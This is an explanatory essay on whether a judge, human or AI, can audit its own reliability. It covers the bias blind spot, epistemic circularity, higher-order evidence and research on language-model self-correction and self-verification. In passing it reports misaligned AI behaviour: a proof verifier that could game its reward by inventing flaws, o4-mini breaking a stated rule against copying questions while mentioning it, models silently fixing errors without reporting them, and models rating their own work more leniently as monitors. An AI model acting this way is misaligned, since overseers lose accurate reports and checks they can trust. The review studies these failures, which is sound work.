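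Mandel and colleagues therefore reject this explanation, although their test was not strong. Each participant saw only one version of each task, and the biases appeared as differences between people who saw different versions. The experiment so measured each person's bias only roughly, and could easily have missed a modest link between what people claimed and how they performed.

They prefer a third explanation, that the questionnaires themselves produce much of the blind spot. A typical item states that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, then asks how strongly the average person shows it. A participant who gives a high rating may only be repeating what the researchers just said. The statement gives participants less information about themselves, so their self-ratings are freer to vary. Self-ratings did vary more in both of their experiments, and far more participants rated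 others above the midpoint of the scale than rated themselves above it (74% against 50% in the first experiment).

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If people do underestimate their own bias, they will also put others above the midpoint more often than themselves, and self-ratings might vary more because people know more about themselves than about the average person. The original blind spot research offers a better argument. Participants also rated one of their parents and generally considered the parent no more biased than themselves, as one would expect if the gap came from statements about people in general. But people may also be generous to their parents. And the questionnaires can't easily explain why the Cornell students saw less bias in predictions they had just made than in their own predictions in general, since both ratings were about themselves.

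Pronin reports that warning people about a bias has had only limited success in preventing it. Teaching them that introspection is unreliable worked better, and removed the blind spot in one of Pronin and Kugler's experiments. But Pronin leaves open whether people taught this way also try to correct their biases. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots benefited less from training against a different bias, so the people who most need such training may gain the least from it.

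Longer teaching may do more to reduce the biases themselves. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports a field experiment in which such classes did so. People who learn to reason better will make fewer errors, which is valuable even if they are no better at spotting the errors that remain.

### What people can report accurately

Some of the evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's thesis is weaker than its fame suggests. They discussed an experiment, published in 1966, that involved a pill and electric shocks. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum post *the limits of introspection* looked up the original paper and reported that it contained nothing about whether participants thought the pill had affected their tolerance of pain. Nisbett and Wilson had relied on unpublished data for that conclusion.

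Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers often tested self-knowledge by asking people how much each feature of an option had mattered to them and comparing the answers with weights calculated from their choices. The calculation assumed that everyone weighted every feature by its importance and added up the results. Many people take shortcuts instead, such as choosing on price alone, so some participants may have looked mistaken because the researchers had the wrong model of how they chose.

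Morris and colleagues repeated this kind of test with models that allowed for shortcuts. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each feature had mattered. The correlation between each person's reported weights and the weights that best explained their choices averaged 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in another. In a third, in which people chose between movies, it averaged 0.57. Across the experiments, only 40% of participants had chosen the way the older research assumed.

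These figures surprised specialists. The researchers described the experiments with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted 0.44 on average. Only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80.

Participants might have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to someone else and paid these observers for accuracy. The observers did fairly well, but the people who had made the choices did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. They seem to have known something about their decisions that could not be learned from the choices. About half of the participants in the experiments with homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations were still high, at 0.75 and 0.82.

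The conditions favored self-knowledge. The table named every relevant feature, and participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They also had little reason to hide what mattered to them, unlike someone who might not want to admit that a candidate's race affected a hiring decision. Accuracy varied widely between people, and questionnaires about how introspective they were did not predict it, so a person who feels sure of their own motives may know them no better than anyone else does.

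In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested awareness of bias more directly. They gave 727 people tasks that induced 11 well-known biases, including the halo effect and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself, then asked them whether and how each bias had influenced them. The correlation between people's reports and the actual influence was between 0.3 and 0.45. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips, in *Introspecting visual biases*, report that people can also detect some biases in what they see, such as a tendency to underestimate the number of objects in a brief display.

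These results count against the claim that people are simply blind to their biases, but they are compatible with a blind spot. The correlation means that people who were more biased tended to report more bias, and it would be the same if everyone underestimated their own bias by the same amount. Even at 0.45, differences in actual bias account for only about a fifth of the variation in what people report, so many individual reports will be badly wrong.

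Introspection therefore seems most informative about what a person knowingly weighed, especially if they were paying attention at the time. It is less reliable when a bias changes how the evidence looks to them. In the experiments with homes, the table stated the quality of each kitchen, so liking a home could not make its kitchen look better. Fingerprint examiners have no such table, and the FBI examiners could have accurately reported which points of agreement they relied on without realizing that looking at Mayfield's print had led them to see some of those points in the blurred print.

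## Can a judge establish its own reliability from the inside?

Even a person who could report every step of their own reasoning would have to use that same reasoning to judge whether the steps were sound. The 18th-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid compared this to asking a man whether he is honest. Both an honest man and a liar would say yes, so asking is useless. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Reid thought it equally useless to test any source of belief by relying on that same source.

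William Alston gave the problem its modern name, epistemic circularity. An argument is epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief, such as eyesight or memory, using premises that come from that source. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) imagines someone who looks out of a kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside. A second person can check by looking too, or by studying photographs of the scene, but either check relies on someone's eyes. If a researcher collected a large sample of such beliefs and found 97% of them true, that would be a good track record only to someone who already trusted perception.

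An argument from perceptual evidence that perception is reliable differs from ordinary circular reasoning because no premise states the conclusion. But nobody has a reason to accept the premises without trusting perception, at least in practice. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises from that same source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are probably all basic.

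### The driver and the fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel made the problem vivid in 2000 with a driver named Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. She has never tested the gauge and has no reason to think it either good or bad. As Titelbaum explains in *Tell Me You Love Me*, she reasons like this:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
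3. So the gauge is right this time.

She does the same on many other days, with different readings, and always reaches step 3. She then concludes that the gauge has been right every time and is therefore reliable. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

Vogel was attacking reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge does work, then under reliabilism Roxanne's beliefs about the tank and the readings are both justified, and her conclusion follows from them by ordinary logic and generalization. She seems to have learned that the gauge works without ever checking it.

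If the gauge is stuck at "full", Roxanne writes down "full" for both the reading and the tank, and records a match. She also records a match if the gauge always shows a quarter of a tank too much. Any gauge would get a perfect score this way. Evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A perfect score is certain whether or not the gauge works, so it doesn't change the probability that it works. If Roxanne checked the tank with a dipstick instead, a broken gauge could fail the test.

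Titelbaum calls this way of checking the gauge a "no-lose investigation". The person doing it knows in advance that it cannot count against the gauge, yet it is supposed to justify trusting the gauge if the gauge is good. In another of Titelbaum's examples, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests, and to make up convincing ones if he has none. The jester's stories happen to be true, but the king has learned nothing, because he would have heard such stories either way. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification should never allow such an investigation to succeed, apart from a few special cases such as those involving memory loss.

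### Easy knowledge and the defense of circular arguments

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which people can learn things from a source before they know that it is reliable. They can use the source to collect facts, then use those facts to conclude that the source is reliable. Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge, because it makes the source's reliability too easy to establish.

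Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it would prevent bootstrapping, but it would also leave them knowing nothing. To know that a source is reliable, they must first know that some of its results are true, and for this they need a source that they already know to be reliable. Since people have a limited number of sources, this reasoning ends up going in a circle. James Van Cleve concluded that any theory that rules out bootstrapping is open to skepticism, the view that people know little or nothing.

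Faced with that choice, many philosophers accept some circularity. Alston argues that people can be justified in believing what they see without first showing that perception is reliable. If so, they can be justified in believing the premises of the track-record argument, and those premises can support its conclusion. Ernest Sosa distinguishes "animal knowledge", which requires only a true belief from a reliable source, from "reflective knowledge", which also requires a coherent view of why the source is reliable. A circular argument can help a person build that view. Critics reply that Roxanne could acquire reflective knowledge about her gauge just as easily.

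Alston admits that a circular argument for a source's reliability cannot rationally persuade anyone who really doubts the source, because that person will also doubt the premises. He later conceded, more damagingly, that a crystal-ball gazer could use the same argument. If the crystal ball is reliable, the gazer can use its own record to show that it is. Because the argument works equally well for crystal balls, it cannot help anyone decide which sources to trust.

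The defense is weaker still for someone who already has evidence of bias. Michael Bergmann points out that a person with a reason to distrust their color vision has a reason to distrust all their beliefs about colors, including any they might use to defend it. The same applies to a fingerprint examiner who learns that information about a case can sway experts' decisions. Rereading old cases and finding every decision sound will not remove the doubt, because the examiner has the same reason to distrust the rereading.

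The examiner also can't argue that circularity is unavoidable. It may be unavoidable for basic sources of knowledge such as perception and memory, but fingerprint comparison is not a basic source, since researchers can test it against ground truth, as Ulery and colleagues did. Most professional judgments can be tested this way, at least in principle, so a professional who relies on self-review alone usually can't blame the limits of human knowledge.

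### Finding errors and certifying accuracy

A judge cannot prove its own reliability this way, but it can sometimes discover that it is unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Alvin Goldman's suggestion that people would notice if their vision were randomly unreliable, because their visual beliefs would constantly contradict each other. But if their vision were systematically wrong, those beliefs might all fit together, and people would trust their eyes as much as they do now.

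A judge can use a consistency check to find its minimum error rate, but not to confirm that it is accurate. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice, without remembering its first answers, and reverses 10. Each reversal contains exactly one error, so at least 10 of the 200 answers (5%) are wrong, which is enough to refute a claim of 99% accuracy. The other 90 pairs of answers could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If the judge reverses nothing, the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The same limits apply if two people, or two language models, each answer the questions once.

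When the examiners tested by Ulery and colleagues changed a wrong exclusion on the recheck, a laboratory could have seen that the pair of prints needed another look, even without knowing the correct answer. The errors they repeated would have looked like well-confirmed decisions. The technicians in Charlton's story about blood counts would have done even better on a consistency check, because their bias made their counts too uniform.

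### What to do with evidence of one's own unreliability

A judge who accepts evidence of their own unreliability cannot coherently remain as confident as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains that someone who is more than 99% sure of a claim, and knows they are that sure, cannot coherently think there is more than a 5% chance that they are wrong about it. They must either lower their confidence or dismiss the doubt.

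Philosophers disagree about how people should respond to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well they are judging the evidence. A standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is a pilot named Aisha who correctly works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the pilot feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get the right answer only half the time.

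The pilot's altitude has no bearing on how much fuel she has, and a person on the ground with the same readings would have no reason to worry. Yet she would be reckless to head out over the ocean. Bias can put a judge in the same position. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* describes a detective whose friend is a suspect, and who knows that the friendship makes it easier to believe the friend is innocent.

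David Christensen argues that Aisha should become less confident, and that she must set her calculation aside when deciding how far to trust it. Otherwise she could reason that hypoxia can't have affected her because she got the right answer, which is no better than Roxanne's reasoning about the gauge. Adam Elga proposed a similar rule for people who disagree, that their confidence in being right should equal the chance of being right they would have given themselves before thinking the question through, given what they know about the circumstances. Roger White derived a more general version, the Calibration Rule, under which a person's confidence in a conclusion should equal their expected reliability on the question, which is 50% for Aisha.

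Opponents object that this ignores good evidence. Some think Aisha should remain confident because her instruments support her conclusion. Others, known as level-splitters, think she should believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Sophie Horowitz replies that a pilot who reasoned this way on many flights could count every calculation as a success and conclude that hypoxia had never affected her.

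Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa describe a harder case for the Calibration Rule. Anton and Ana study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, and only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under the rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton's better reasoning doesn't entitle him to more confidence than Ana. Sliwa and Horowitz suggest that both should instead be 60% confident in whichever conclusion the evidence supports. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Ana can't follow this advice, because she is mistaken about what the evidence supports.

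Miriam Schoenfield compares the dispute to planning when to leave the house. Someone who must leave at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10, even though planning to leave at 10:30 would be better if they could stick to it. Believing whatever the evidence supports works very well for people who do it perfectly, but people who may be impaired or biased do better with a plan that allows for their mistakes. This favors the Calibration Rule as advice for a self-audit, since Anton and Ana cannot tell from the inside which of them reasoned well.

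The theory behind the rule remains unsettled. Before takeoff, a pilot would agree that, given the instrument readings, her state of mind in flight has no bearing on how much fuel is left. The standard rules for updating probabilities require her to hold the same view in the air. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield explores treating one's own reasoning like an instrument with a known error rate. She finds that this works only if the doubt isn't really about what it is rational to believe.

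Self-doubt could also spread to every belief. Christensen and Vavova therefore distinguish between having a good independent reason to think oneself mistaken and merely lacking an independent reason to trust oneself. If people had to revise their beliefs whenever they lacked such a reason for trust, the result would be skepticism. So an examiner doesn't have to abandon a decision just because bias is possible, but a record of errors by examiners in similar conditions is a reason to be less sure of it.

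### A worked correction

In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor diagnoses an embolism, a blocked blood vessel, and then realizes that they haven't slept for 36 hours. Suppose the doctor feels 95% sure of the diagnosis. Suppose also that the hospital has records of 100 similar patients whom equally tired doctors examined, and that scans later showed that 20 of them had an embolism. The doctors had judged 80% of the patients correctly, both among those with an embolism and among those without. (These figures are invented.)

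It might seem that the doctor should now be 80% sure. But the tired doctors diagnosed an embolism in 16 of the 20 patients who had one and in 16 of the 80 who did not, so only half of their 32 diagnoses were right. With *b* for the share of patients who have the condition and *r* for the doctors' reliability, the probability that a diagnosis is right is

*b·r* / [*b·r* + (1−*b*)(1−*r*)] = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5

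Yoaav Isaacs has stressed that estimates of one's own reliability must account for such base rates. If the doctors had done no better than chance, *r* would be 0.5 and the formula would give *b*, or 20%, so the doctor should be as confident as before examining the patient.

Sherrilyn Roush's version of the correction also uses how sure the person was. Suppose the tired doctors had recorded this, with the following results:

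| Tired doctor's judgment | Patients | Patients who had an embolism | Corrected probability of an embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, very sure | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Embolism, fairly sure | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| No embolism | 68 | 4 | 6% |

A doctor who is very sure should therefore lower their confidence from 95% to 70%. The evidence about the patient still matters because it determines how sure the doctor was, and so which row applies. The correction can also raise confidence if people in the same position have tended to be underconfident.

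The doctor might claim to cope with lack of sleep unusually well. If there is an even chance that the record doesn't apply and that 95% is accurate, the corrected figure is 82.5%, halfway between 95% and the record's 70%. But the doctor needs a reason for the exemption that doesn't depend on this diagnosis seeming right. Many people think they are less biased than average, so feeling like an exception is weak evidence of being one.

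The correction depends on the scans. If the tired doctors had decided for themselves which patients had an embolism, their record would have been perfect, like Roxanne's. Even an accurate record corrects only the doctor's confidence. It implies that about 6 in 20 such confident diagnoses are wrong, but the doctor would need another scan to find out whether this is one of them.

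## Can a language model find the errors in its own answers?

The tired doctor could correct their confidence only because the hospital had a record of similar cases and their outcomes. Researchers can build such a record for a language model by giving it problems with known answers and asking it to check its work. The first results, in 2023, looked promising. In Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it over several rounds. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, the model writes notes on what went wrong before trying again.

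Later that year, Huang and colleagues reported that models could not reliably correct their reasoning this way without outside feedback. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recounts that attempts at correction could even make the answers worse. Outside feedback makes the task much easier, because a model that revises only when someone tells it that its answer is wrong can never turn a right answer into a wrong one.

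Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the conflicting findings in 2024. According to *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* in Communications of the ACM, they found that many reported successes came from experiments whose poor instructions produced mediocre first answers that were easy to improve. Other successes came from tasks in which wrong answers were easy to recognize. They concluded that the main obstacle was detecting errors. Models did better with external tools or after training designed for self-correction.

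Since then, developers have trained models to reconsider their reasoning as they write. Researchers have also found that some of the earlier failures depended on where the error appeared in the conversation.

### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it fails to use knowledge it has. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. For the question 1 + 1, for example, the planted error is "The answer is 3." If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

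Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

Blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right answer | error in the user's turn)

A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's turn and 20 of the same 100 in its own turn has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A blind spot of zero means the model recovers from errors equally often in both turns.

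The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school word problems with a mistake inserted by another model, and 448 harder problems with genuine mistakes from model-written solutions. Tsui tested 14 open models without special training in reasoning and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. This table shows the average share of problems on which the models ended up with the right answer.

| Problems | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
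|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Grade-school word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from fewer than 1%. Few companies let outsiders write the beginning of a model's reply, so Tsui could test only two closed models. Their blind spots were smaller, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, but both models are now old.

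The last column shows what happened when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. But because every answer in the benchmark is wrong, the experiment can't show how often the same word would lead a model to abandon a right answer, which matters to a user who doesn't know which answers are wrong.

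Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training. Developers mostly use polished sample answers, and the people who rate answers prefer polished ones, so the training data contains few examples of a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several datasets. The typical answer contained none in five common datasets. In two large sets of answers written by reasoning models, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Those answers are also much longer, so the count exaggerates the difference.

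A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui further trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, over 98% of them unrelated to mathematics, and its blind spot fell by 76%. Part of this fall is an artifact of the formula, because the model also became worse at correcting users' errors on two of the three problem sets. But most of the fall was real, since on the word problems the model recovered from 2% of the errors in its own turn before training and 36% after.

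Tsui also changed the internal processing of two small models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and Tsui measured the average difference between the numbers for errors in the model's turn and those for errors in the user's turn. Subtracting five times this difference while Llama 3.1 8B processed an error in its own turn raised its recovery rate on the word problems from 2% to 31%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. The model's internal representation of whose turn it is therefore causes part of the blind spot. Adding "Wait" barely changed that representation, so it seems to work in some other way.

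Nobody asked the models in these experiments to check anything, so the experiments are not quite self-audits. When the error was in the model's own turn, the model was already partway through its reply, whereas an error in the user's turn came before the reply began. Tsui therefore claims only that the conversational role matters, and makes no claim about authorship.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a false claim in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and explicitly asked the model to audit that reasoning and identify any mistake. In other versions they also repeated the claim outside the reasoning, for example in a user message or in a block of text labeled as memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, each on 30 problems the model had failed to correct when nobody asked it to check. In 10 of the 12, at least one outside location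 made the model significantly more likely to identify the claim as wrong, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tested a version that repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning. This raised the rate by only 7 points for the model they used. Telling that model to distrust its earlier thoughts did not help much either.

The error's location affected the final answers far less than it affected explicit corrections. Models often worked out the right answer again without mentioning the false claim, so some apparent failures to correct an error were failures to report the correction. This doesn't hurt users who read only the answer, but it does hurt those who rely on the audit to learn which steps were wrong. Location can still affect the answer, at least on some problems. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B normally solved, its final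 answer repeated the planted error 83% of the time when the error was in its own reasoning, and at most 3% of the time when it came from outside.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation of the blind spot that does not hold up. They use a single number to describe how an error grows or fades as a model writes, and argue that the blind spot appears exactly when this number is at least 1. But their formula implies that, whenever the number is at least 1, any added word, however weak, would remove the blind spot. They reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait" by setting the number to 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot. They also report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models whose individual figures average about 36%.

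### Errors the models made themselves

Planted errors are often ones that the model would never have made, so testing with them reveals little about inherited bias. Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, giving three small models (each with 7 to 8 billion weights) their own wrong answers as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer for about 74 of 988 errors (7.5%), with rates from 4.3% to 10.8% across six sets of errors.

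The same models did much better with planted errors. Qwen2.5-7B recovered from 58–90% of planted errors placed in the user's turn, depending on the problem set, but from only 5–6% of its own natural errors. Inherited bias would produce this gap, since the same weights made the natural errors and checked them.

But the sample left out any error that a model noticed and fixed while answering, so it contains the errors that were hardest for that model to see and is not a clean measurement of inherited bias. This selection also fixes the model's score in its own turn at zero, which makes the blind-spot formula useless here. Some of the 74 errors might have disappeared if the model had tried again in its own turn, so hiding the authorship may have helped less than 7.5% suggests. Tsui treats the figures only as a lower bound on how many of these errors the models had the knowledge to catch.

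The problems may also have been too hard. When Tsui left out the two most difficult sources of mathematics problems, the models corrected 10.5% to 12.5% of the remaining mathematical errors in one collection. A model also got credit only for reaching the right answer, so one that spotted the mistake but couldn't solve the problem counted as a failure.

Researchers could separate inherited bias from difficulty by showing each model another model's wrong answers to the same problems. If it caught many more of those errors than of its own, it would probably be repeating its own mistakes when it reviewed itself, but if it caught no more, the problems may be too hard for it.

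Models do somewhat better on easier problems when asked to check. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 grade-school word problems, then showed each model its wrong answers, labeled as its own, and asked it to verify each step.

| Model | Errors | Called wrong when asked for a verdict | Corrected when asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% |
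| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |

Altogether the models corrected 93 of the 346 errors, or 27%. Claude 3 Haiku corrected far more errors than it recognized, presumably by solving the problems again. Chen and colleagues describe similar silent corrections. The verdicts are hard to interpret because they cover only wrong answers, so a model that called everything wrong would score 100%.

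DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate model tested but corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li concludes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which resist correction. This is plausible, but with only 30 errors, the difference in correction rates could easily be due to chance. Also, the models themselves classified the errors as shallow or deep.

Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models could correct an error when told where it was. When Li instead gave models their own guesses about the location, the correction rate fell from 27% to 16% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude 3 Haiku, though it rose for DeepSeek-Chat. Wrong guesses may have led the models away from the actual errors.

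A model can also repeat the same kind of mistake after reconsidering its answer. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models wrote or searched for test questions under explicit rules, including one against copying existing questions. They then reflected on their failures and tried again. Their results improved, but 85% of the new attempts repeated the original type of failure. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying while choosing a prohibited question.

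### Models that revise as they reason

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and developers train them partly by rewarding correct final answers. The working often includes false starts and corrections, so these models learn from the kind of text that the polished examples leave out. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning a model recovered slightly more often from errors in its own turn than from the same errors in the user's turn.

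The Qwen3 models show this most clearly, because the same weights can run with or without reasoning. When errors were planted in its own turn, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 12% of the time without reasoning and 84% of the time with it. Without reasoning but with "Wait" added, it reached the right answer 87% of the time. Chen and colleagues also tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which identified every planted error wherever it appeared, though in only 57 trials.

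But reasoning models seem to correct their own natural errors far less often. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analyzed 3,427 chains of reasoning from each of eight open reasoning models, across five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each point where the reasoning reached a possible answer and counted everything after the first as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

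The 2% figure understates how useful reflection was, because most first answers to easier problems are already right. If 80% of a model's first answers and 83% of its final answers are right, reflection has removed 3 of every 20 errors, or 15%. Kang and colleagues also did not count corrections that a model made before its first answer, when much of the useful checking may happen.

They then trained two ordinary models on worked solutions with different amounts of reflection. The models trained on six possible answers per problem were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on one. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. The models seem to have learned to solve problems better from the examples of checking, but not to get better at finding their own errors.

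Reasoning models also check in the wrong places. Kang and colleagues found that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas the fingerprint examiners tested by Ulery and colleagues had some sense of which decisions to recheck. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that reflective steps often make up about a third of a model's working, whether or not the problem needs them. A long chain of working that often repeats "let me check" is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

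### Models trained to check their own proofs

Rewarding right answers does not teach a model to judge its reasoning, since flawed reasoning can lead to a right answer. Nor does it help with proofs, where the reasoning is the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model asked to write and assess a proof tended to call it correct even when a separately trained verifier could easily find flaws.

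They began by building that verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. The developers trained a model to predict these scores, with a reward of 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians'. The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof a low score while inventing the reasons, so they trained a second model to check whether the alleged flaws were real. With the second model's feedback, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the second model itself.

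Next they trained the author to assess itself honestly. It wrote a proof and a self-assessment, and the reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the accuracy of the self-assessment. If the self-assessment describes any flaws correctly, the extreme cases work out like this:

| Proof, according to the verifier | Model's assessment of its proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Rigorous | 1.00 |
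| Rigorous | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Rigorous | 0 |

The model gets a higher reward for an accurate assessment than for an inaccurate one, whatever the quality of the proof. Since a rigorous proof gets the highest reward, the model does better to fix any flaw it finds than just to admit it.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It revised the best ones based on the flaws it had found, and stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and when it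 failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real flaws in its own proof.

This is strong evidence that training can make self-audit useful, because the same model wrote and checked the proofs and people established the ground truth. But the ability originally came from the mathematicians' scores. The model also learned to agree with the verifier during training, so it could have learned to miss the same kinds of flaws that the verifier regularly missed. Running 64 checks with the same weights would not reveal those flaws.

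Research problems are a harder test. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini, writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe running it on 700 open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, it offered solutions to 212 of them, and mathematicians could grade 200. Of these, 137 (68.5%) were wrong, 50 were correct only under an unintended reading of the problem, and 13 (6.5%) solved the problem as intended.

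Aletheia's checking was better than it appears from these figures. If the 488 problems for which it offered no solution all count as failures, it failed on at least 625 problems and offered wrong solutions to 137 of them, so it withheld an answer in about 78% of its failures. Most of the solutions it offered were wrong because it could solve so few of the problems. The tired doctors' diagnoses had the same weakness, since most of their patients did not have an embolism.

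Aletheia did better in February 2026 on FirstProof, a set of ten unpublished results from mathematicians' current research. InfoQ (2026) reports that experts accepted six of its solutions, and that for the other four problems it either reported finding no solution or ran out of time. An OpenAI model solved about five, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Aletheia offered no wrong solutions this time, but it had only four failures. A system that withholds 78% of its failures would withhold all four about 37% of the time, so this doesn't show that Aletheia's self-checking had improved.

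### When checking is easier than solving

Self-checking works best when a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognize. Factoring a large number can take enormous computation, for example, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. Researchers call this difference in difficulty a generator-verifier gap, and it probably explains many of the early successes that Kamoi and colleagues considered unrepresentative.

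The checking need not be very good. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that self-checking improves accuracy as long as its errors stay within certain limits. The simplest case shows why. Suppose a share *s* of a model's attempts at a problem are right, its check accepts a share *k* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, and the model tries afresh after every rejection. The probability that the answer it finally accepts is right is

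*s·k* / [*s·k* + (1−*s*)*f*]

Accuracy among the accepted answers is higher than *s* whenever *k* is greater than *f*, meaning the check accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If 60% of attempts are right and the check accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, accuracy rises to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.20), or 71%. But if the model's check accepts all its wrong answers, *f* is 1 and accuracy falls to 55%, because the check rejects only right answers. Self-correction can make a model worse in this way, as Huang and colleagues observed.

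*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the great majority of open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object, such as a pair of factors, that someone could quickly test. Even where such an object exists, somebody has to write a program that tests it correctly. In July 2026, two problems were removed from a collection of 50 of this kind because their programs might have failed to recognize correct solutions.

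Mathematicians can make a model's proof easier to check by having the model write it in a formal language that a computer can verify line by line. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports such a proof for one of the Erdős problems that Aletheia solved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with formal proofs of this kind.

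## Does a model judge work more leniently when it is its own?

No formal check exists for most of what language models produce, such as medical advice or a decision to forward an email. Developers who want this work reviewed often ask a model to rate it, and the rating may depend on whether the model produced the work itself. Researchers have tested for this in two ways.

There are two ways to test whether a model judges its own work more leniently. The first is to show it the same work twice and change only the apparent author. If the model rates the work as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own, it has a self-attribution bias. The second is to have the model judge several answers, including its own. If it scores its own answers above others of equal quality, it shows self-preference. Self-preference is harder to establish, because the model's own answers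 may actually be better.

### The same work in a different place

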